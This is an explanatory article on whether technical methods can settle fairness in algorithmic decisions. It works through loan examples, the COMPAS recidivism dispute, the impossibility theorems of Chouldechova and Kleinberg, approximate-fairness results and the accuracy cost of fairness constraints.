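# Can technical methods settle fairness in algorithmic decisions, or is human value judgement needed?

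## How decisions are made from predictions, and how fairness is measured

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether organisations treat groups of people fairly when they use statistical models to make decisions. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, employers to decide whom to interview, welfare agencies to decide whom to investigate, and courts to help decide who is released on bail. Most of the research concerns protected groups, whose members share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that the law restricts as a reason for unequal treatment or that people otherwise consider a suspect reason for it.

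Psychometricians were already studying the fairness of educational tests in the 1960s, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Fairness in prediction drew wide public attention in 2016, in a dispute over whether a tool for predicting re-arrest was biased against black defendants. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, conditions that a decision system must meet to count as fair. Most of them require some rate to be equal across groups. Several of the criteria conflict, and people disagree about how much technical work can settle and how much needs human judgement.

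### From past records to a decision

Organisations use predictions when they have to decide before they can know a fact that matters to the decision. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay, but it learns who repays only after lending. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) calls this unknown fact the "decision-relevant attribute", though it is more commonly called the target.

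The bank starts from records of past borrowers. Each record holds what the bank knew when the person applied (income, employment, credit history) and a label, the recorded value of the target for that person (repaid or did not repay). A learning procedure finds patterns that connect the inputs to the labels and produces a model, which turns a new applicant's details into a risk score S, an estimate of how likely the target outcome is. Let V stand for everything the bank knows about an applicant, and let Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Y = 0 if not. S is an estimate of P(Y = 1 | V), the probability of repayment given V, so a high "risk score" here favors the applicant.

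The bank then needs a threshold, the score at which refusal changes to approval. The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that a threshold of one half minimises the cost if a wrong approval and a wrong refusal cost the same. In lending, they rarely do. In the chapter's example, a bad loan loses six times what a good loan earns. A loan then breaks even when the chance of repayment is six in seven, so a profit-seeking bank would refuse anyone who scores below about 86%.

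The same score can lead to different decisions. If a defendant has a high estimated risk of missing a court date, a judge can detain the defendant, or the court can send a text-message reminder. For this reason, *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that unfairness lies in the rule for using the estimate, and that the question of whether a model is fair in itself is incomplete until someone specifies that rule.

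The chain need not involve machine learning or end in an automatic decision. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education, DUO, checked whether students who received a grant for living away from home actually lived away from home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. A simple set of rules gave each student between 0 and 180 points based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. DUO sorted the points into six categories and counted students with 60 points or more as high risk. Human analysts then followed instructions on whom to investigate. Here the target was improper receipt of the grant, so a high score was unfavourable to the student.

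### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each apply to a bank for loans. In group 1, 400 would repay, and in group 2, 200 would. These shares, 40% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. A real bank would not know them, because it never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid. Using a model, the bank in this example approves 75% of the people in each group who would repay and 10% of those who would not.

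| | Group 1: would repay | Group 1: would default | Group 2: would repay | Group 2: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 | 60 | 150 | 80 |
| Refused | 100 | 540 | 50 | 720 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 200 | 800 |

Statisticians call this kind of table a confusion matrix. An approved applicant who would repay is a true positive, and an approved applicant who would default is a false positive. A refused applicant who would have repaid is a false negative, and a refused applicant who would have defaulted is a true negative.

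Reading down the table's columns gives the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of people who would repay that the bank approves. It is 75% in both groups (300 of 400 in group 1 and 150 of 200 in group 2). The false positive rate is the share of people who would default that the bank approves, and it is 10% in both groups (60 of 600 and 80 of 800). Reading across the rows gives precision, the share of approved people who would repay. It is 83.3% in group 1 (300 of 360) and 65.2% in group 2 (150 of 230). Precision is lower in group 2, even though the error rates are the same, because a smaller share of the group would repay.

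Overall accuracy does little to reveal this. The bank decides correctly in 84% of cases in group 1 and 87% in group 2, where accuracy is higher because the bank correctly refuses so many people.

In lending, the person wronged by a mistake is usually a false negative, a creditworthy applicant whom the bank turned away, but in DUO's checks it was a false positive, an honest student under investigation. *Classification* describes this reversal as a frequent source of confusion. Anyone who compares error rates across fields has to check which outcome counts as positive.

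### Five criteria

Let D = 1 if the bank approves an applicant, and let A be the applicant's group. Five criteria then have short definitions.

- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity: the bank approves the same share of each group. P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 2).
- Equal opportunity: of the people who would repay, the bank approves the same share in each group. P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2).
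- Equalised odds: equal opportunity holds, and the same equality holds for the people who would default, so that P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = 2).
- Predictive parity: of the people approved, the same share repays in each group. P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 2).
- Calibration within groups: people with the same score repay equally often in each group. P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 2), for every score s.

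Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a slightly stricter version of calibration, in which the repayment rate at each score must be the same in each group and also match the score. For example, about seventy of every hundred people with a score of 70% should repay in each group. The difference matters little in practice, since relabelling each score with its repayment rate turns the looser version into the stricter one.

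The confusion matrix is enough to test four of the five.

| Criterion | What it compares | Group 1 | Group 2 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | 36% | 23% | No |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 75% | 75% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | True and false positive rates | 75% and 10% | 75% and 10% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Precision | 83.3% | 65.2% | No |

So the same 2,000 decisions are fair by two of these standards and unfair by the other two. Mitchell and colleagues link the disagreement to whose position each criterion reflects. Equalised odds fits the position of the applicants, who can object if equally creditworthy people in the other group fare better. Predictive parity fits the position of the bank, which knows only whom it is about to approve when it makes the decision.

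Demographic parity does not use the true outcomes, so a bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully in group 1 and picking 360 applicants at random in group 2. About 72 of those 360 would repay and 288 would default, yet the approval rates would match at 36%. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave early examples of decisions that meet this criterion and are plainly unfair to individuals. However, demographic parity is useful to auditors because it is the only one of the five criteria they can check without knowing the true outcomes. DUO's auditors, who measured demographic parity, had data on 298,882 students for the years they studied but knew whether the grant was proper for only the 3,179 whom the agency had reviewed by hand.

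Measuring calibration requires the scores used to make the decisions. Suppose the bank's model gives only four different scores, and the bank approves everyone who scores above 50%.

| Score | Group 1: applicants | Group 1: repay | Group 2: applicants | Group 2: repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 280 | 252 | 40 | 36 |
| 60% | 80 | 48 | 190 | 114 |
| 20% | 465 | 93 | 120 | 24 |
| 4% | 175 | 7 | 650 | 26 |

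These scores produce exactly the approvals in the loan example. They are also perfectly calibrated within groups, since each score in the table matches the repayment rate in both groups. For example, 60% of applicants with a score of 60% repay. But predictive parity fails, because most approved applicants in group 1 have a score of 90%, while most in group 2 have a score of 60%. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows more generally that a score can be calibrated in every group and still yield unequal precision once someone applies a threshold, because the groups' scores are distributed differently.

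There are many other fairness criteria. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists twenty, including some that compare similar individuals or rely on a causal model.

### Why leaving out the protected characteristic is not enough

Most researchers think poorly of "fairness through unawareness", the obvious remedy of keeping the protected characteristic out of the model.

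DUO scored more than 350,000 students using rules that did not refer to ethnicity or migration. The rules gave more points to students who were in vocational education or lived near their parents, traits that were more common among students with a non-European migration background. Holstege and colleagues grouped the 2014 students into three clusters without using ethnic data. The rules had classed 50% of students in one cluster as high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the others. The auditors had no data on the background of individual students, so they used grouped figures from the national statistics office to estimate that about 41% of the first cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 17% and 10% of the others. Although these percentages are estimates, there is little doubt that the share was highest in the first cluster. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised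 for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

Three inputs were enough to do this. The problem grows with hundreds of inputs, because many weak clues add up to a strong one. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history, where a visit to one website reveals almost nothing about a person's sex, but a few thousand visits together can predict it well. Hardt and colleagues use the term "redundant encodings" to mean that the protected characteristic is still present in the data, spread over other inputs. If group membership helps to predict the target, a learning procedure will pick it up from those inputs, and the model without the characteristic will behave much like the model that had it.

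Removing every trace of group membership from the data would not help either. In the extreme case, a bank knows only that 600 of its 2,000 applicants will repay, so the best score it can give everybody is 30%. Approval rates must then be equal, which satisfies demographic parity, but the score is too low for group 1 and too high for group 2, so calibration within groups fails. Some criteria also require knowledge of the group. Hardt and colleagues' method for reaching equalised odds generally sets a different threshold for each group, and an organisation with no data on group membership will struggle to check whether it meets any of the five criteria.

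### Four meanings of "settle"

Whether technical methods can settle fairness depends on what "settle" means, and the word covers at least four different tasks.

One use of technical methods is to measure a gap between groups. Each of the five criteria describes a relationship among group, outcome, and score or decision, so anyone with the full figures can check whether it holds. Real audits use samples, which makes their results less certain. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises computing a single number and comparing it with a fixed cut-off, such as the American "four-fifths rule", under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. In the loan example the ratio is 64%, well below that cut-off. If the 2,000 applicants are a random sample, the gap of 13 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4 points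 either way. With only 50 applicants in each group, the margin would be about 18 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. Statistical tests account for this uncertainty, but they do not reveal the cause of a gap, such as a prejudiced lender or inequalities that arose long before anyone applied.

Technical methods can also show which combinations of fairness criteria are possible. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that certain criteria can hold together only in special cases. They said they did not intend to recommend what to do about the conflict.

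A third task is to find the best rule for a stated aim. Once someone has assigned a loss to each kind of mistake and chosen equalised odds as the criterion, the method of Hardt and colleagues can use an existing score to compute the rule that satisfies equalised odds with the lowest expected loss. The calculation has a definite answer, but it takes the losses and the criterion as given.

The remaining task is to choose the aim. A bank might want the highest profit, or it might accept less profit to lend to people who have had little credit. Mitchell and colleagues hold that such goals can conflict and that more data will not resolve the conflict. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Bian and You report that some reviewers and colleagues in computer science regard mathematical correctness as far more important in designing a fairness measure, and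 social considerations as somebody else's job. Bian and You strongly disagree. Technical facts also enter into arguments about the aim. Hardt and colleagues prefer equalised odds to demographic parity partly because a perfectly accurate predictor always satisfies equalised odds but can violate demographic parity. It is an open question how far such facts can narrow the choice that people must make.

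## Why the main fairness criteria cannot all be met

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Northpointe developed it and sold it to courts and jails across the United States. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

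In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS for racial bias. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. It counted defendants as reoffending if police jailed them for a new offence within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. A false positive is a defendant who scored 5 or more and did not reoffend. The counts give the following rates.

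| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (reoffended) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica stressed the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to score 5 or more. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants.

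According to Chouldechova, Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that black and white defendants who scored 5 or more were about equally likely to reoffend. The last row of the table supports this, and ProPublica had published those figures too. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who said they were not advocating for COMPAS, replied separately in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They checked whether each risk level meant the same for both groups. Of defendants labelled low risk, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants reoffended. The figures were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. The two groups' rates are close at medium and high risk but differ more at low risk.

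Flores and colleagues also objected to how ProPublica used the scale. Northpointe had designed it for people on probation or parole, but ProPublica applied it to people awaiting trial and merged the medium and high categories. But the merging does not explain ProPublica's result. Chouldechova still found large gaps in error rates at a stricter threshold, and when ProPublica counted only the high category, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely labelled high risk.

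The three parties had tested equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration on the same records, and their findings could all be true at once. Within months, researchers proved that no realistic tool could have met all three criteria. People still argue over which criterion suits this kind of tool.

### Why equal precision forces unequal error rates

Chouldechova's proof rests on an identity that connects precision, the base rate and the two error rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The group then contains

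- N × p × TPR true positives, and
- N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives.

By the definition of precision, there are (1 − precision)/precision false positives for each true positive. Dividing the second count by the first, setting the result equal to this ratio and solving for FPR gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

This follows from the definitions of the rates and holds for any yes-or-no rule that selects at least one true positive. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates must differ in proportion to p/(1 − p), the odds of the outcome in each group. The only exception is a rule that makes no false positives, because its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups.

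In the loan example, the bank had equal error rates but a precision of 83.3% in group 1 and 65.2% in group 2. Suppose it now wants 83.3% precision in both groups and keeps the true positive rate at 75%. For group 1, with a base rate of 40%, the false positive rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 10%, as before. For group 2, with a base rate of 20%, it is 0.2/0.8 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 3.75%. The bank could approve only 30 of the 800 people in group 2 who would default, instead of 80. Someone who would default would be 2.7 times as likely to get a loan in group 1 as in group 2. Keeping the false positive rate at 10% in both groups would require a true positive rate of 200% in group 2, which is impossible.

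These rates are mathematically compatible, but the bank may be unable to achieve them. Its model gives only four scores. To reach a precision of 83.3% in group 2, the bank can approve at most all 40 applicants who score 90% and about 11 of the 190 who score 60%. The group's true positive rate then drops from 75% to about 21%.

The Broward County counts satisfy the same identity. For black defendants the three factors are 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72, which multiply to a false positive rate of 44.9%. For white defendants they are 0.65, 0.69 and 0.52, which multiply to 23.5%. Much of the gap comes from the first factor, the odds of reoffending. With the same precision and true positive rate as black defendants, white defendants would have had a false positive rate of 27.5%, far below 44.9%. Chouldechova describes the unequal error rates as a direct consequence of predictive parity in a population with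 unequal base rates. The identity does not fix the size of the gap, however, because the other two factors can also vary.

Such a gap can do real harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives defendants above the threshold the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the choice were between release and 100 days in jail, the Broward County rates would mean that black defendants who would not reoffend spend about 21 more days in jail, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

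The identity also helps to explain the effect of a mistake in ProPublica's data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had built their data set in a way that left too many reoffenders in it. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error rates hardly change, because each concerns only the people who reoffended or only those who did not, so the mistake does little to weaken ProPublica's main finding. Precision depends on the mix of the two groups, so COMPAS was less precise than the published figures suggested.

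### The conflict in the scores themselves

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores before anyone applies a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, in the strict form, where each score matches the actual rate.
- Balance for the positive class: people for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people for whom the outcome is false have the same average score in each group.

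The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates from decisions to scores. According to the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. In the loan example, 80 applicants in group 1 have a score of 60%, and 48 of them would repay. Their scores also add up to 48. Calibration guarantees this match at every score, so within each group the scores add up to the number of people for whom the outcome is true. Let x be the average score of the negatives in a group and y the average score of the positives. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

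(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

If both balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in the two groups, so the left side of the last equation is too. The right side must then also be the same in both groups, which requires equal base rates. The division fails only if y = 1. In that case x must be 0, so every positive has a score of 100% and every negative a score of 0%, which is perfect prediction.

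The bank's scores are perfectly calibrated, but they differ between the groups even among applicants who would have the same outcome. Applicants who would repay score 68.6% on average in group 1 and only 53.3% in group 2. For applicants who would default, the averages are 20.9% and 11.7%. On average, a creditworthy applicant in group 2 therefore looks worse to the bank than one in group 1.

Better statistical technique would not resolve the conflict. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues holds even if the predictor knows the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of features, which no real bank does. More information would remove the conflict only if it completely separated the positives from the negatives. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to people as much as to software. A judge or loan officer who estimates probabilities from experience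 must violate at least one of the three conditions whenever base rates differ and the estimates are imperfect. Handing the decision back to a person does not remove the conflict and may hide it, since people seldom write their estimates down.

Kleinberg and colleagues give an example that involves no prejudice. Suppose more women than men carry a certain disease. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must then do at least one of three things: give skewed estimates for at least one sex, give male and female carriers different average scores, or give men and women who are not carriers different average scores.

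Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds when base rates differ between groups. The share of a group that a bank approves is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If TPR and FPR are the same for both groups, the approval rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). In the loan example, this is 20 points × 0.65 = 13 points, the difference between 36% and 23%. The approval rates match only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which would mean that the bank approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) makes the same point with graphs and concludes that a classifier that performs well has to trade one criterion against the other.

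Some of the criteria can be met together. The loan example has calibrated scores and satisfies equalised odds, but not equal precision. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem concerns average scores, while equalised odds concerns the decisions that result when the bank applies a threshold. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out in 2021 exactly when calibrated scores can also satisfy equalised odds in this way.

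*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* also describes a 2020 result by Jung and colleagues, in which people decide whether to obey the law partly in response to the decision rule. If the evidence about individuals has the same distribution in both groups, the rule that minimises crime has equal error rates. This is a strong assumption, and the result does not reconcile equal error rates with predictive parity.

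### When the rates only have to be close

So far the criteria have required exact equality. Auditors would never find it in a sample, and few organisations would insist on it. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore proved an approximate version of their theorem. Suppose a score meets all three conditions to within a relative error of ε. Then either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or the positives have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

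f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

As ε approaches zero, f(ε) does too, so a score that nearly meets the conditions must come from a case close to one of the two exceptions. But the square root makes the bound loose at the tolerances people are likely to use. When ε is 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105, and when ε is 5%, it is about 0.32. At a 5% tolerance, the theorem rules out nothing for groups whose base rates differ by less than 32 points.

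*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a bound that shrinks in direct proportion to the tolerances. For a calibrated score, the gap in base rates multiplied by the score's average error cannot exceed a weighted average of the two balance gaps. If base rates are 5 points apart and the score is off by 0.3 on average, that weighted average must be at least 1.5 points. A difference that small would be hard to detect in an ordinary audit.

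The same is true of decisions. Suppose the bank's two groups had base rates of 30% and 25%, and the bank kept a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 10% in both. Precision would be 76.3% in one group and 71.4% in the other. Predictive parity would still fail, but the gap would be about 5 points instead of the 18 in the original example.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue from cases like this that the impossibility theorem has made people too pessimistic. They say practitioners are usually content with approximately equal rates, and therefore ask how many combinations of rates fall within a chosen tolerance.

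They first give a formula for overall accuracy and the two error rates. If the groups' base rates differ by d and each of the three rates may differ between groups by up to γ, the feasible share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, three quarters of the pairs are feasible. With the same tolerance and base rates 10 points apart or less, all of them are. However, accuracy is an easy test to pass. In the loan example, accuracy differed between groups by only 3 points, while precision differed by 18.

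No simple formula exists when precision replaces accuracy, so Bell and colleagues used a computer to count the feasible combinations of rates in steps of one percentage point. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations were feasible as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

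They then used real data on Ukrainian school-leaving examinations, Portuguese pupils at risk of failing, Taiwanese loan customers, Bangladeshi patients at risk of diabetes, and respondents to an American census survey. The five data sets gave 32 pairs, each combining a prediction task with a characteristic such as sex, race or education. For each pair, an optimisation program searched for a set of people of a given size whose selection would be fair by three measures at once. Each group's false positive rate, false negative rate and precision had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group, and overall precision could not fall. In the main experiment, 30% of the people selected had to be selected wrongly, to imitate an imperfect model.

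| Task and grouping | Base rates | Share of people a fair rule could select |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, by sex | 44.3% and 48.7% | Any share |
| Long travel time to work, by race | 48.5% to 69.2% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes risk, by sex | 44.8% and 90.1% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian language exam, by sex | 4.3% and 10.7% | None |
| Loan default, by education | 10.5% to 25.4% | None |
| German exam, rural and urban | 27.0% and 8.6% | None |

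The program found a fair selection at every size in 15 of the 32 pairs, at only some sizes in 14, and at none in 3. Bell and colleagues attribute the differences to the gap between base rates and to how close they are to 50%. The ratio of the base rates explains the three failures more simply. The highest base rate was at least 2.4 times the lowest in all three, and it was not much more than double in any other pair. One would expect this, because the tolerance is itself a ratio.

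In Broward County the ratio of base rates is only 1.3. The identity shows that a tool could in principle have had a true positive rate of 62% for both groups, false positive rates of 34% for black and 29% for white defendants, and precision of 66% and 58%. The ratio between the groups would then fall within the window of 0.8 to 1.2 on all three measures, and the tool's overall accuracy for each group would be about the same as COMPAS's. So unequal base rates made some disparity unavoidable, but they did not by themselves require one group's false positive rate to be nearly double the other's. The county could get closer to those figures with COMPAS scores only by using a different threshold for each race, which has its own drawbacks.

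The experiment's result of "29 out of 32" is weaker evidence than it appears, because the optimisation program selected people using every person's true outcome. The experiment showed that a fair set of people exists, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would select such a set using only what an organisation knows when it makes the decision.

The test is also easier to pass when few people are selected, and in all 14 partial successes the feasible range began at the smallest selection size, 5%. A rule that selects few people misses most of the positives in every group, so the false negative rates are all close to 100% and their ratio is close to 1. Suppose a rule finds 12% of the qualified people in one group and 6% in another. The false negative rates are 88% and 94%, a ratio of 1.07, which easily passes even though qualified people in the first group are twice as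 likely to be chosen.

### Who sets the tolerance

With approximate fairness, an organisation may no longer have to give up a criterion, but someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable and in what units to measure it.

Whether two groups' error rates count as equal can depend on whether they are compared by difference or by ratio. Bell and colleagues give the example of false positive rates of 0.2% and 4%, which pass a 5-point tolerance although one is twenty times the other. That is why the experiment used ratios. The loan example has a milder version of the same problem. Equal precision forced false positive rates of 10% and 3.75%, which a bank with a 10-point tolerance could describe as fair but a bank that compared ratios could not.

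A small tolerance can still have serious effects. In Broward County, the false positive rate for white defendants was 23.5%, and the window of 0.8 to 1.2 would allow a rate 1.2 times as high for black defendants. Among the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, that would mean about 84 more people wrongly labelled as higher risk than if the rates were equal. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to those people, which could be a check-in with a supervisor or weeks in jail.

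Bell and colleagues advise organisations to set the tolerance beforehand, in consultation with stakeholders and subject experts, and do not claim that mathematics can determine it. An organisation that chooses its tolerance after seeing the results can pick one it already meets. Once the tolerance is set, Bell and colleagues' free software can check whether a fair selection is possible within it for a given data set. This is useful because a group that wants a tolerance of 2 points can learn early that no model could achieve it.

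Someone also has to choose the groups before setting the tolerance. Splitting people by both race and sex, rather than by race alone, can widen the gap between the highest and lowest base rates but cannot narrow it. In the census task on income, the gap grew from 20 to 30 points, and the largest share that a fair rule could select fell from 50% to 35%. In the task on travel time, however, the feasible range widened even though the gap also grew.

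### How far the criteria diverge in measured systems

The theorems show that a conflict must exist, and experiments can show how the criteria behave in working models. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested methods that adjust a model's decisions after training, in eight evaluations from different fields. Each method aimed at one criterion at a time, and neither equalised odds nor demographic parity was consistently easier to approach. For one model, trained on data about students, adjusting for equalised odds reduced the equalised odds gap by 64%, while adjusting for demographic parity reduced the demographic parity gap by only 9%. For another, trained on American medical survey data, adjusting for demographic parity reduced the demographic parity gap by 81%, while adjusting for equalised odds reduced the equalised odds gap by 12%.

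Fairness measures also conflict outside yes-or-no decisions. *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) used records of homeless services to compare two reasonable measures. One was how much a household gained over its worst option, and the other was how far it fell short of its best. The two measures gave different answers on whether the system favoured households with children.

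Attempts to express disagreement between fairness measures as a single number are less convincing so far. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes a "Fairness Disagreement Index", which is 0 when all measures agree and has no fixed maximum. One face recognition model scored between 1.10 and 1.14 and another between 0.99 and 1.05, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement. But the test grouped people by the first letter of their names, not by a protected characteristic, and it left out predictive parity. In the reported group results, accuracy and both error rates even agree on which group fares best and which fares worst. The index may be high partly because the published formula does not adjust for the fact that high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad.

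Small groups can also exaggerate a gap, because the usual measures compare the best-treated group with the worst-treated one, whatever their size. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, a model trained on the COMPAS data had an equalised odds gap of 1.000, the largest possible. Excluding groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, which removed 8 of the 1,235 people, reduced the gap to 0.296.

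## What meeting a fairness criterion costs in accuracy

Fairness criteria conflict with one another, and they can also conflict with an organisation's other goals, such as profit or public safety. Researchers usually study this second conflict as constrained optimisation. They find the rule that maximises a chosen quantity, then find the best rule among those that meet a fairness criterion. The difference between the two results is how much meeting the criterion reduces that quantity. People often call this reduction a cost in accuracy, although the quantity is seldom simply the share of correct decisions.

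### The best rule without a fairness criterion

Suppose a bank gains 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default. If an applicant repays with probability p, the bank's expected gain from approval is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4.

The expected profit on a loan is zero at p = 0.8, so the bank should approve applicants at 80% or above and refuse everyone else. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. An applicant's group does not appear in the formula, so the most profitable rule uses the same threshold for everybody.

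*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proved the same for courts that decide whom to detain before trial. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining that defendant brings a net benefit of p − c, so the court does best by detaining everyone whose p is at least c and nobody else.

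The bank in the loan example approved everyone who scored above 50%, which makes sense if a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns. If each repaid loan earned 1 and each default cost 4, the bank would lose money, because its 450 good loans would earn 450 and its 140 bad ones would cost 560. Raising the threshold to 80% would leave only the applicants who score 90%, 280 in group 1 and 40 in group 2, and the bank would make a profit of 160.

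The new threshold also changes which fairness criteria the bank meets, although the model and its scores are the same. Before, the bank met equalised odds and approved 75% of the creditworthy people in each group, but it failed predictive parity. Now it meets predictive parity, with 90% precision in both groups, but fails equalised odds because it approves 63% of the creditworthy people in group 1 and 18% in group 2.

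### Who decides what a mistake costs

A bank can use its accounts to calculate how much a default costs it. That figure leaves out what a creditworthy applicant loses when the bank refuses them a loan, and what happens to a borrower who takes on a debt and cannot repay it. Deciding whether to count those losses, and how heavily, is a judgement about whose interests matter.

Even the bank's own figure depends on which outcome the bank counts. Hardt and colleagues studied American credit scores, for which lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620. About 18% of people at that score failed to pay on at least one account over the following 18 to 24 months, but the chance of default on a single new loan was only about 2%. If lenders break even at 620, a default costs them 4.6 times what a good loan earns on the first measure and 49 times on the second.

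Medical thresholds contain similar implicit ratios. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses an estimate from earlier medical research that patients typically benefit from diabetes screening if their risk is above 1.5%. That threshold implies that finding one case is worth about 66 unnecessary screenings.

The harm of detention is harder to quantify. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that every violent crime is equally bad and that detention does the same harm whoever is detained, though they point out that jailing the sole carer of young children arguably does more harm than jailing someone without children. They also prove that each share of defendants a court might detain corresponds to a particular value of c, the weight given to the harm of detention. A county that has jail places for 30% of defendants and fills them has therefore set a value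 for c, even if nobody has stated it.

An organisation's capacity can affect its decision threshold more than its stated priorities do. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) gave weights to missed cases, false alarms and the gap in true positive rates between groups, and computed the best single threshold for each set of weights. If that threshold selected more people than the organisation could handle, they raised it until the number fitted. The capacity limit determined the final threshold in over 80% of the configurations they tried. That percentage depends on the limits and weights they chose to test, so it does not measure how often this happens in practice. Still, when capacity is tight, an organisation's choice of weights may make no difference to the final threshold.

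### Why most criteria need a threshold for each group

The most profitable way for a bank to meet demographic parity is to accept the highest scorers in each group, say the top 10%. If the groups' scores are distributed differently, the bank needs a different score threshold for each group.

Suppose a court has equal false positive rates across groups but, within one group, detains some low-risk people and releases some higher-risk people. It could release a few of the low-risk people and detain some of the higher-risk people instead. A smaller share of the higher-risk people are harmless, so the court can detain more people than it releases while keeping the same number of harmless people in jail. The false positive rate stays the same and the court prevents more crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use this argument to prove that the best rule with equal false positive rates must set a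 risk threshold within each group, and the thresholds will almost always differ between groups.

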